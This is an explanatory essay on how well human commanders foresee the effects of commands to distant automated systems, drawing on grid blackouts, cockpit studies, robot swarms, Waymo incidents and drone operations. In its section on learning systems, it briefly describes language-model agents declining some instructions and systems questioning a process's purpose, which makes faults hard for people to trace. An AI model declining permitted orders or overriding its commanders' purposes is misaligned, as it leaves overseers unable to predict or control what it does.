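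Several people may also command the same network at once, like the police dispatcher and the ambulance crew who both want green lights. Suppose their routes cross at six junctions, and at each one the software serves whichever request came first and makes the other vehicle wait 30 seconds. If the police asked first, the ambulance loses three minutes, but a rule that put medical emergencies first would shift that delay to the police. The dispatcher could learn the ranking rule in advance, but not what the ambulance crew is about to request.

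Siemieniuch and colleagues regard this as an ethical decision left to software, and say that how to design an interface all the users could trust is an open problem. A published ranking rule would at least make the software's part predictable, but neither driver would learn from it who else was on the road.

A commander's orders can also conflict with a machine's standing instructions. In 2011, the California operator ordered four units with a combined capacity of 218 megawatts to start. While they were still warming up, the scheme protecting Imperial's transformer switched off 432 megawatts in Mexico.

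### Systems that learn

Every device discussed so far follows fixed rules. Prediction gets harder when the rules can change, as with the robots that learn to travel from A to B. Siemieniuch and colleagues divide this kind of learning into three loops.

In first-loop learning, a system gets better at a process that stays the same. A network might map the data paths set out in its owners' contracts and report any that are slow. People can still trace a fault, because the data follows those paths. In second-loop learning, the system changes the process. The network might send data through a different computer because that is faster. If a term has a slightly different meaning on the new computer, the resulting error can be very hard to find. In the hip-joint network, "ready on Friday" might mean finished at one firm and delivered at another, so the joints would be late even though every message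 arrived correctly.

In third-loop learning, the system also questions the purpose of the process. According to the paper, this could make it "almost impossible" for people to solve problems in the network, since they would have to reconstruct an AI system's reasoning before they could tell a fault from a decision. A commander may already not know how a system with second-loop learning will carry out an order, and third-loop learning adds a more basic doubt about whether the system will carry it out at all.

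They seem to slightly underestimate the risk that first-loop learning will cause trouble where systems are tightly coupled. A factory robot that learns to make its usual delivery two minutes faster may arrive before the next machine is ready, and the people who run that machine may not know about the change.

In 2015, most of this was about the future. By 2025 and 2026, companies were using software agents built on large language models, which can plan a task themselves and choose which programs to run. These agents don't fit neatly into the scheme. An agent can carry out the same order differently from one day to the next even if nobody has retrained it, so one successful trial is weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a conventional program. This means a system can now be unpredictable in the second-loop sense without learning on the job. Language models also decline some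 instructions, which is perhaps a mild form of the third loop.

Other learned controllers are more consistent. If engineers train a neural network to set a furnace's temperature and then keep its weights fixed, it will normally give the same output for the same readings. But no engineer wrote the rule it follows, so it is hard to tell by inspecting the network how it will respond to a combination of readings that nobody has tried.

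Systems that don't learn can also produce surprises. The devices that blacked out San Diego followed fixed settings. According to the published accounts, so did the power plants that disconnected one after another in Spain in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout is a useful test case because the grid's operators had spent the previous half hour giving commands to fix a different problem.

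The different problem was oscillation. Power was surging back and forth across the grid, much as weights joined by springs swing against each other. One episode ran from 12:03 to 12:08 and another from 12:19 to 12:22. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* describes how the Spanish and French operators responded with measures from a protocol they had agreed between them. They connected extra lines, set a direct-current cable between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power, and reduced exports to France. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that the fixed setting on the cable had been highly effective against oscillations over the years.

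The measures worked, and they raised the voltage. The reason is fairly simple. Alternating-current equipment can produce or absorb something called reactive power. Producing it pushes the voltage up, and absorbing it pulls the voltage down. A transmission line does both. The amount it produces depends on the square of its voltage and hardly varies, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current:

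produced ∝ V², absorbed ∝ I².

When the current in a line falls by half, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount, so the voltage rises. Spreading power over ten extra lines and exporting less of it both reduced the current in the lines. The voltage had also dipped at times during the oscillations, and the operators had disconnected some reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) to bring it back up.

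The operators very probably expected the side effect, a rise in voltage. Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, states in the lecture *Iberian blackout* that the rise was "NOT unexpected". ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the measures as "naturally leading to voltage increase" in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on its official investigation, and adds that the voltage stayed within the permitted range. Neither source is testimony from the control room, and busy operators can overlook an effect even when it follows naturally from physics. But ENTSO-E also reports that reconnecting reactors helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, and people don't usually reconnect reactors unless they have noticed that the voltage is rising.

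The next events seem to have been a surprise. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report, describes how large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage. When they generated less they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across several regions almost immediately after that. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage again, and in about 78 seconds Spain lost over 2.5 gigawatts in total.

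Bialek identifies the direct cause of the collapse as an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage control, which engineers understood well enough separately. But to foresee the collapse, the operators would also have had to know how other people's equipment was behaving. Some plants had protective settings that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Several large conventional generators were absorbing less reactive power than required, without penalty. Rooftop solar panels were disconnecting, and no grid operator could see how many. An operator who assumed that everyone was following the rules would have predicted that the grid would keep working.

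The automatic defences also failed to account for voltage. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and the standard response is to cut off some customers so that demand matches supply again. On 28 April the defences did this as planned. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so, as Bialek explains, disconnecting it raised the voltage and caused more plants to trip.

Someone with the right data and a reason to look might have found the danger before the blackout of 28 April 2025. Power Magazine reports that the investigators found its root causes remarkably similar to those of an incident in southeast Europe the year before. Their simulations also showed that a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) does call the event the first of its kind in Europe, which partly excuses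 the failure to foresee it.

The operators also had few ways to act on what they did know. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected. The rest was available and would have helped, but someone had to decide to connect each reactor and then do it by hand. The operators had disconnected some of these reactors minutes earlier.

### What calculation can and can't settle

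After the 2011 blackout, investigators from FERC and NERC built a computer model that closely reproduced the whole sequence. The cascade could therefore be calculated, at least by people who had months to do it and the answers to about 500 data requests. This raises the question of whether a fast enough computer with all the data could always warn a commander in time.

Computer scientists study a precise version of this question, called reachability: starting from here, can the system ever get into a given state? Take a water tank 100 centimetres deep. A pump raises the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute. A sensor switches the pump off when the water reaches 90 centimetres, but the signal can take up to 3 minutes to arrive. The highest possible level is

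90 + (2 × 3) = 96 centimetres,

so the tank can't overflow. We know this without simulating every possible afternoon. The calculation gives a limit on what can happen, which is often all that a commander needs.

The tank is a small example of a hybrid automaton, a mathematical model that combines quantities that change smoothly, like the water level, with switches between modes, like the pump going on and off. Power grids and driverless vans fit the same description. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can answer the reachability question for every hybrid automaton. Such proofs rely on the fact that even simple hybrid automata can act as computers. A level of 1/2ⁿ can stand for the number n, so halving the level adds one and doubling it subtracts one. With a few such quantities and some rules for switching, the automaton can run any computer program. To know whether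 it will reach a certain state, you would have to know whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can always determine that.

This result rules out a single method that works for every possible model, but it may still be possible to predict whether a particular grid will stay within its limits this afternoon. Henzinger and colleagues also identified a class of automata for which an algorithm always gives the answer. In these, each quantity changes at a rate between fixed bounds, and it resets whenever those bounds change. For some other kinds, an algorithm can determine what will happen within a fixed time, such as the next ten minutes. Engineers can often use a cautious estimate, as with the tank, that may raise false alarms but won't miss a real overflow. The calculations can still be slow for large systems.

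In practice, a wrong model is probably a bigger obstacle than an impossible calculation. Suppose a neighbour's pump also feeds the tank, at up to 2 centimetres a minute, and goes on and off with the first one. The water can now reach 90 + (4 × 3) = 102 centimetres, enough to overflow the tank. The first calculation left out the neighbour's pump, though its arithmetic was correct. Imperial's studies before the 2011 blackout went wrong in much the same way, since they showed that losing the Arizona line would have no effect on the Coachella Valley transformers.

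Some writers are much more pessimistic. Agua, Correia and Gonçalves (2026), in *Systems-of-Systems*, argue that the behaviour of a system of systems can't be fully predicted or designed, and that people should instead probe it, watch what happens and adapt. They illustrate this with ten systems that are all linked to one another. There are 45 links, each of which can be on or off, so the number of possible arrangements is

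2⁴⁵ = 35,184,372,088,832.

With trillions of combinations, they argue, it is hardly possible to establish cause and effect.

Agua and colleagues are right that nobody can examine 35 trillion cases, but a corridor with 45 light switches has just as many arrangements and nobody finds it hard to understand. How the parts affect one another matters more, and we can learn little about that from the number of combinations. Their paper offers a conceptual argument and no data, and its advice to probe and adapt is clearly risky when a probe might black out a city. The advice suits systems that respond slowly and in which mistakes do little harm, such as a delivery network on a quiet day.

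Grid operators limit the number of combinations they have to check by considering one failure at a time. Under the N-1 rule, an operator with 45 lines has to check 45 cases, one for the loss of each line. Checking every pair as well would add 990. Computers can run the single-failure checks quickly, and the results are good enough that lines trip regularly without most customers noticing. Imperial had software running these checks on 8 September 2011. Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped, it showed that if one Coachella Valley transformer failed, the other would overload past the point where it disconnected. There was still time to reduce the load on both, but the operator on duty wasn't monitoring the results, and the alarms made no sound.

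## How well do people foresee what a distant system will do?

The operator at Imperial had a correct forecast on a screen but wasn't watching it. A commander needs to have the forecast in mind when giving the order, and being able to calculate it is not enough. Most research on how well people do this comes from aviation. Pilots ought to be good at it, since they train for years, sit inside the machine they command, and have strong reasons to pay attention.

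### Surprises in the cockpit

An automation surprise occurs when automated equipment does something its operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested how well 20 airline pilots could anticipate their own equipment during an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours flying with this kind of equipment, and the other six were finishing their training on it.

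The aircraft was a Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a whole route automatically. In one of the system's modes, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot has chosen, and in another the system maintains the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. The system also changes modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches its target height or climbs so steeply that its speed becomes unsafe. So a pilot has to know which mode is active and what will trigger the next one. During the flight, an instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller, and at quiet moments the pilots answered questions about what the aircraft would do.

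Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with the routine tasks of changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The pilots did much worse in less familiar situations.

| Task | Pilots who got it right (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
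| Name all three ways to switch off the approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 |

The take-off question shows how a sensible command can have the wrong effect. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, keeps pushing the throttles towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back to stop the aircraft without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did thought it was merely standard procedure. Seven pilots also knew no way of switching off the approach mode, which flies the aircraft down towards the runway. They would have to do so at once if a controller told them to turn away from another aircraft.

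These scores don't show how often pilots are surprised on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods built the simulated flight around situations they already knew to be troublesome, most of them rare. In a real aircraft, a pilot might also feel the throttles moving and hold them back, as two participants said they would. The equipment is more than thirty years old, although a later simulation on the more advanced Airbus A320 again produced mode errors and surprises.

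Experience helped less than one might expect. Sarter and Woods found major differences between experienced pilots and newcomers on only three tasks. One was programming a descent to avoid traffic, where none of the experienced pilots had trouble but five of the six newcomers failed. Airline pilots program descents all the time but very rarely abandon a take-off at 40 knots, so they can fly for a thousand hours without correcting a wrong idea about the autothrottle.

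### Why supervising makes prediction harder

Mica Endsley's model divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A dispatcher reaches the first level by noticing that a driverless van has stopped, the second by realising that a flooded road is in the way, and the third by anticipating that the van will turn round and head for a street festival.

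Informed command depends mainly on projection, which depends on the other two. In Sarter and Woods's simulated flight, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the radio signal that guides a landing had failed. They were looking directly at the display, but the only sign of trouble was that an indicator had disappeared. Once they knew about the failure, only about half could say what its consequences would be.

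According to *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), drivers, pilots and firefighters are moving from performing a single task to monitoring one or more automated ones. This change seems to weaken projection in particular. Someone steering a boat makes a small prediction with every turn of the wheel and soon finds out whether it was right, but may go for hours without predicting anything while watching an autopilot steer.

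In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on it fully did worse and had poorer situation awareness than those who had kept some part in the decisions. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation, including the one by Endsley and Kiris. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders match and −1 if they are opposite. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29).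 Specialists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Automation seemed to harm performance after a breakdown much more when the machine chose the action as well as analysing the situation. Across six experiments with such machines, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured it, so this figure is best treated as a hint.

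Researchers also dispute whether the effect holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that it was absent among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the study had not properly tested for it. Several of them had carried out the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own work. The pooled evidence on experts is thin either way, since students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three.

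Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) report a large recent test in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They gave 204 university students a simulated air traffic control job that consisted largely of projection. The students had to judge whether two aircraft at the same height would come within five nautical miles of each other and, if so, send one higher. Half the students had software that found and resolved these conflicts. The other half had software that only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, so they still had to work out which pairs would come too close. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

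When the software missed a conflict, students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it. Airliners in the simulation flew at speeds such as 510 knots, or about 262 metres per second. In that time, such an aircraft covers

262 × 12.1 ≈ 3,170 metres,

which is about a third of the minimum separation. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students who had mostly watched could still project the aircraft's paths, only later. Whether that matters depends on how much time there is, as it does when a dispatcher has to stop a van.

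Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they were feeling. When a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the student became 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Greater fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. Students performed better as their trust in the software rose, which does not fit the idea that trust simply makes people complacent. In an earlier study by the same team, rising trust had slowed people down. The team suggests that trust may help when it reflects a better sense of when the software will fail.

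Failures are much more frequent in experiments than in most workplaces. In the air traffic study, one occurred about every 15 minutes. In the driving simulator used for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), the automation silently steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers had also warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions. By contrast, the scheme that finally cut off San Diego in 2011 had never operated before. People who expect a failure within minutes have a good reason to keep predicting what the system will do, so these experiments probably understate how badly a supervisor would predict its behaviour after years without a failure.

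It isn't certain that supervisors stop paying attention, though. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on drivers as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others didn't.

### When to command a swarm

The pilots and students could at least picture the paths of the machines they dealt with. The movement of a swarm, a group of simple robots, is harder to picture because it emerges from each robot following local rules and responding to its neighbours.

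Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100 by 100 metre area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so keeping the swarm together mattered.

The operator's main command was a compass heading for the whole swarm. Each robot misjudged its own orientation by a random amount, so the robots set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each one then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose three robots receive the command to go north and start off 40 degrees to the left, 10 degrees to the right and 60 degrees to the right. If they can all sense one another, they will agree on

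(−40 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 10 degrees to the right.

Robots ordered to head north can average their headings with their neighbours' until they all move together, though not quite north. In a large swarm, where each robot can sense only those within four metres, agreement takes several rounds. A new heading from the operator brings the errors back, and the averaging has to start again. An operator who sees the swarm scattering and quickly sends a correction can therefore scatter it further.

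Walker and colleagues call the remedy neglect benevolence, meaning that it can help to leave the swarm alone for a while after a command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* gives the idea a formal definition. One way to express it is in terms of time. If the operator waits for w seconds before sending a new command, and the swarm then needs S(w) seconds to reach the new goal, the total is

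T(w) = w + S(w).

Waiting to give a command saves time if the wait plus the time the swarm then needs is less than the time it would need if commanded immediately. For example, a swarm that is halfway through forming a circle might need 60 seconds to form a square if the operator interrupts it now, but only 40 if the operator first waits 10 seconds for it to settle. Waiting would then save 10 seconds overall.

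The experiment supports this idea only in part. In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture took another 10 seconds to come back. Operators sent fewer headings, about 18 on average compared with 28 without the delay, and the swarm stayed better connected. But they also found fewer targets, 16.71 on average compared with 19.86. Being forced to wait seems to have helped the swarm hold together, but it didn't make up for the harm the delay did. A clearer test would have been to ask some operators to wait between commands, with no delay on the link.

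People also differed in how often they used a second command, which told the robots to keep an even distance from one another. The swarms of frequent users covered more ground but strayed further from the intended heading than those of people who seldom used it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many targets they found. Even with the delay, operators often gave this command before they could see the effect of their last heading command, so they were acting, knowingly or not, on a forecast.

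People can get better at such forecasts. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, asked people to change a swarm from one shape to another and compared when they gave the command with the best possible time to give it. With practice, people came close to the best time, and a suitable display helped. Timing also mattered in the 2011 blackout, when the effect of disconnecting one line reversed within ten minutes. The people in the swarm experiment could try again and see how they had done, but grid operators can practise for a particular blackout only in a simulator, and only if its designers anticipated that blackout.

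### What distance takes away

Remote systems are usually automated too, so people can easily blame distance for problems that the software causes. Sarter and Woods's cockpit study helps separate the two. They chose a simulator without motion or an outside view because they needed neither to study the flight management system. Their pilots therefore worked from instruments, roughly as a remote pilot does, and misjudged what the software would do. A pilot on the ground would probably make the same mistakes, and so would many in the air.

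Signal delay is the effect of distance that experimenters can most easily isolate. The swarm study isolated it by having the same people do the same kind of task with and without delay. They found about 16% fewer targets with the delay. When the display also showed where each robot was about to be, they found 18.86 targets on average despite the delay, which was not significantly different from the result without delay.

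That forecast was easy to make because the robots moved at a constant half a metre per second, so a robot travelled only 10 metres in the 20 seconds between a command and the first sight of its effect. A delay does most harm when the remote system can change speed or direction during it. If a van could be moving up to 3 metres per second faster or slower than expected, its position is uncertain by 0.6 metres either way after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and by 60 metres either way after 20 seconds.

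Delays as long as those in the swarm study are realistic under water, where robots may communicate by sound. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres per second in the sea, so it takes 10 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. Delays studied in remote driving are much shorter. *Operating in the Unknown* analyses three simulator experiments in which a total of 114 people drove remotely with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay and rated the experience. A vehicle travelling at 13 metres per second moves 2.6 metres in that time, which is enough to hit a parked car in a narrow street but hardly affects whether the driver can foresee the next junction. The ratings also measure how the delay felt, which may differ from how much it impaired driving.

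People often cope with longer delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and making another. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell observed this in the 1960s among people operating a mechanical hand by remote control. The method largely replaces foresight with feedback. It works well for picking up a rock on the seabed, because the rock stays where it is, but very badly in traffic, where other vehicles keep moving while the operator waits.

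Cameras also show less than a person on the spot would see, and how the picture is displayed matters. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) compared all-round driving videos shown in a headset and on an ordinary screen. People using the headset were faster and more accurate at choosing the right response. With an ordinary screen, a remote driver has to decide where to look before seeing what is there, and so has no reason to look back when a cyclist comes up from behind.

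Sound and motion are harder to replace. A driver who feels the wheels slip on ice will expect the next bend to be slippery too, while a remote driver may learn of the ice only when the picture starts to slide. A captain on the bridge notices a change in the engine's vibration without looking for it. Such cues help people foresee trouble because they often come before it. An engineer can send some of them over the link as data, but only if somebody has thought to measure them.

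Employers also tend to give a remote operator several vehicles, and this may be the biggest loss. Robotics researchers use the term neglect tolerance for how long a robot can go without attention before its performance suffers. If each van can run for 9 minutes without help and then needs 1 minute of the dispatcher's time, the dispatcher can in theory look after

1 + 9/1 = 10 vans.

But the dispatcher returns to each van after 9 minutes of thinking about others. If it takes 2 minutes to work out what has happened in the meantime, each intervention lasts 3 minutes and the number falls to

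1 + 9/3 = 4 vans.

The sum also assumes that the vans need help at different times. If a bridge closes, all four may stop at once. The dispatcher then has to foresee how each instruction will affect the vans still waiting, since sending them all down the same side street could block it.

### The school buses in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker gave a wrong answer to a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

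At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

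The agent's answer seems very likely to have contributed, since the car had stopped correctly and moved off after the agent replied. However, the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account is subject to change. It isn't yet clear whether the car would have waited if the agent had said "Yes" or said nothing. Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus.

The agent's answer also can't explain all the incidents. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta that September. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, so it evidently thought the software needed changing. The incident with the agent happened about a month later. Another followed on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to the same investigation, according to the Austin radio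 station Talk1370 (*NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026).

Remote assistance is officially information or advice, but here the advice had much the same effect as a command. The agent's mistake was about what was happening at the time, since anyone who knew that the bus was loading children could have predicted that driving past it would be dangerous. The agent apparently failed at one of the two lower levels of situation awareness, perceiving the signals or understanding them, and so could not make use of the third, predicting what would happen next.

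The wording of the question may not have helped. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could be the answer to either. It also doesn't mention what the car will do next. An agent who read "May I drive past this bus?" might have looked more carefully at the picture. Investigators will presumably want to know what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and how many other cars were waiting.

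### Watching for hours

Distance can also help people judge well. In its doctrine on drones, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that a crew who watch a place for hours, under less stress, may make better decisions than a pilot overhead. A drone can stay in the air much longer than a fighter jet and carries a richer set of sensors. Its crew are in no danger, so fear is less likely to make them mistake a civilian for a threat, and they can wait for a better moment to act.

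This is a good argument about perceiving and understanding a scene, and it also applies to some kinds of projection. A crew who have seen children leave a school at three o'clock on several days can expect them to do so again, while a pilot who arrived five minutes ago can't. But hours of watching reveal little about rare events, because these seldom happen while anyone is watching. Watching the scene also doesn't show the crew what the drone's software will do if the link fails. They need to have seen the link fail before or learned about it in training.

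Low stress helps only up to a point, because people also make worse decisions when they have too little to do, as may happen on a long watch over an empty road. The doctrine's comparison also slightly favors the drone crew by giving them plenty of time and the pilot very little. If a drone arrives five minutes before its crew have to decide, they lose most of that advantage and still have to deal with the camera and the delay.

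Civilian operators can benefit from distance in similar ways. In a study of remotely operated forklifts, Mutzenich found that switching between video feeds was a strength because it could show operators more than they would otherwise see. A remote driver might have a camera on the far side of a load that a driver in the cab would have to look around. Distance also helped the swarm operators somewhat, since the delay stopped them from interfering so often.

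### What people can learn to foresee

People seem to foresee an outcome well when they have often given the same command and quickly seen the result. Most of a pilot's routine work meets these conditions, and so does timing commands to a simple swarm, with practice. Much of a van dispatcher's work would too. People can learn this way even when the system is distant or automated, as long as they find out what happened.

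People predict poorly when a system changes mode in ways they rarely see, when a command's effect depends on what the system is doing at the time, and when a failure gives no sign. They are probably even worse at predicting effects on other people's equipment, because the feedback goes to someone else. The Loughborough planner could bring forward orders for twenty years and become an excellent judge of delivery dates without learning anything about postponed operations.

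A commander may also be unaware of these gaps. When Sarter and Woods compared their results with earlier surveys, they found signs that pilots overestimated how well they understood the flight management system. After the simulated flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots who use only a few familiar modes may never find out that they are wrong about the others. An employer should therefore not rely on a dispatcher's own opinion of whether they can foresee what a van will do. It would be better to put the van in an unusual situation in a simulator and ask the dispatcher what happens next.

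## What changes when the command takes effect in another environment, culture or legal system?

Simulator training prepares a dispatcher for particular streets and road users and one set of traffic laws. Siemieniuch and colleagues list environment, culture and legal framework in a single phrase without explaining them further. It helps to consider them separately, because knowing about one is little use with the others. A dispatcher may know exactly how a van handles ice without knowing what nearby drivers mean when they flash their headlights, or that the van has to stop for a school bus.

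### Untested roads and weather

A machine's test record covers its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic and tasks engineers designed and tested it for. The record is a poor guide to how the machine will behave outside those conditions, and it can be hard to tell which change will affect its behavior.

Yan Wang and colleagues measured this for driverless cars in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020). They took programs that locate other vehicles in three dimensions, trained them on recordings from one place, and tested them on recordings from another. One set of recordings came from around Karlsruhe and the others mostly from American cities. Accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because of differences in car size rather than weather or light. American cars are bigger on average, so programs trained in Germany drew boxes around them that were too small.

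In tests of this kind, a program gets credit for a car only if its box and the real car overlap by at least 70%. Suppose that, seen from above, the program draws a box 3.9 metres long and 1.7 metres wide inside a car that is 4.8 metres long and 2.0 metres wide. The overlap is

(3.9 × 1.7) / (4.8 × 2.0) = 0.69,

so the program fails on a car that it has detected. On a road, the same error could misplace the far end of the car by 0.9 metres.

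Correcting for average car size recovered much of the lost accuracy. The fault was therefore easy to fix once known, but an engineer worried about American weather would have looked for the wrong cause. The experiment tested one part of a driverless car on recordings, so it doesn't show how many crashes would follow. Companies also now train on far more varied data than these researchers had.

More data hasn't removed the problem, though. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). One drove into flood water in Texas in April 2026, which ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links to a recall of about 3,500 vehicles. Flood water can look much like a wet road, and its depth doesn't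 show on the surface.

The environment can also change while a machine stays in the same place. Malfunctions during a power cut are one reason for the public scrutiny of driverless cars in San Francisco, as DiFeliciantonio reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). After an outage there in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They got past more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some held up traffic while they waited. Asking for confirmation is sensible when one light fails, but it can block the streets when a whole district loses power. Even someone who had watched the cars handle many isolated failures would have had little reason to expect this.

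### Misreading people

A machine that works exactly as it did in testing will still produce different results among people who behave differently. In 2017, Marie Pelé and colleagues reported that about 42% of the pedestrians they observed at crossings in Strasbourg crossed against a red light, compared with about 2% in Nagoya. A dispatcher who had learned in Nagoya how long a driverless van takes to cross a city centre would probably underestimate the time in Strasbourg.

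People may also interpret the machine in ways its commander doesn't expect. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2018) surveyed 664 people at live demonstrations of driverless shuttles in La Rochelle (France), Lausanne (Switzerland) and Trikala (Greece). Where the shuttles had no marked lane, most respondents believed they had priority over the shuttles. They particularly wanted a sign that the shuttle had detected them, but there was no clear pattern in whether they preferred lights, sounds or words. The researchers thought differences in culture and street layout explained the lack of a clear preference.

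This is fairly weak evidence about culture itself, because the streets differed as well as the people. It also comes from a questionnaire, and people may cross a road more cautiously than they say they would. Still, it suggests that a designer is unlikely to find one signal that works everywhere. Even drivers' signals vary. In Britain, a flash of the headlights often means "go ahead", whereas in many other countries it usually means "I'm not stopping". A remote assistant who misreads the flash could send a van into the path of a lorry.

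A much graver misreading took place in Afghanistan. On 21 February 2010, a crew in Nevada used a Predator drone to follow three vehicles through Uruzgan province for more than three hours, while US special forces were operating some kilometres away. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed up to 23 people, all of them civilians. People flew the Predator remotely, pointed its camera and interpreted its pictures, and other people fired the missiles, so the errors were made by people watching a screen rather than by an autonomous machine.

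Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official inquiry, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported at least one child and later spoke of an adolescent. The crew doubted that there were children, and the ground commander came to believe that the vehicles carried only men of military age. The crew's transcript also shows them reading ordinary behaviour as hostile. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, crew members took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

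A little probability shows what was wrong with that inference. An observation should change our estimate according to how much more likely it is if the suspicion is true:

new odds = old odds × P(prays | fighter) / P(prays | civilian).

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that the travellers are fighters, which is odds of 1 to 4. In rural Afghanistan, perhaps 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians would stop to pray. Seeing the travellers pray should therefore leave the chance at 20%. If the observer wrongly thinks that only 10% of civilians would pray, prayer seems 9.5 times as likely from fighters as from civilians, so the odds rise to 9.5 to 4 and the chance to about 70%. The figures are invented, but they show how ignorance of a custom can make an uninformative observation look like strong evidence.

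Culture probably wasn't the whole explanation. The analysts in Florida were just as distant and foreign, and they still noticed a child. The crew in Nevada seem to have expected an attack on the soldiers they were supporting, and this affected what they accepted as evidence. They could also watch for a long time from safety, which the UK Ministry of Defence regards as an advantage of drones, but more hours of video don't help much if the viewer interprets each new detail using the same mistaken assumption.

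### When the outcome is legal in one country only

A command can have the same effects in two countries but break the law in only one, so the planner in Loughborough could foresee those effects perfectly and still not know that one of them was illegal. Suppose the scheduling software adds an eight-hour night shift at the finishing plant in Turkey. The shift would look normal to the planner because British law lets night staff work an average of eight hours in every 24, but Turkish law limits night work to seven and a half hours in most industries.

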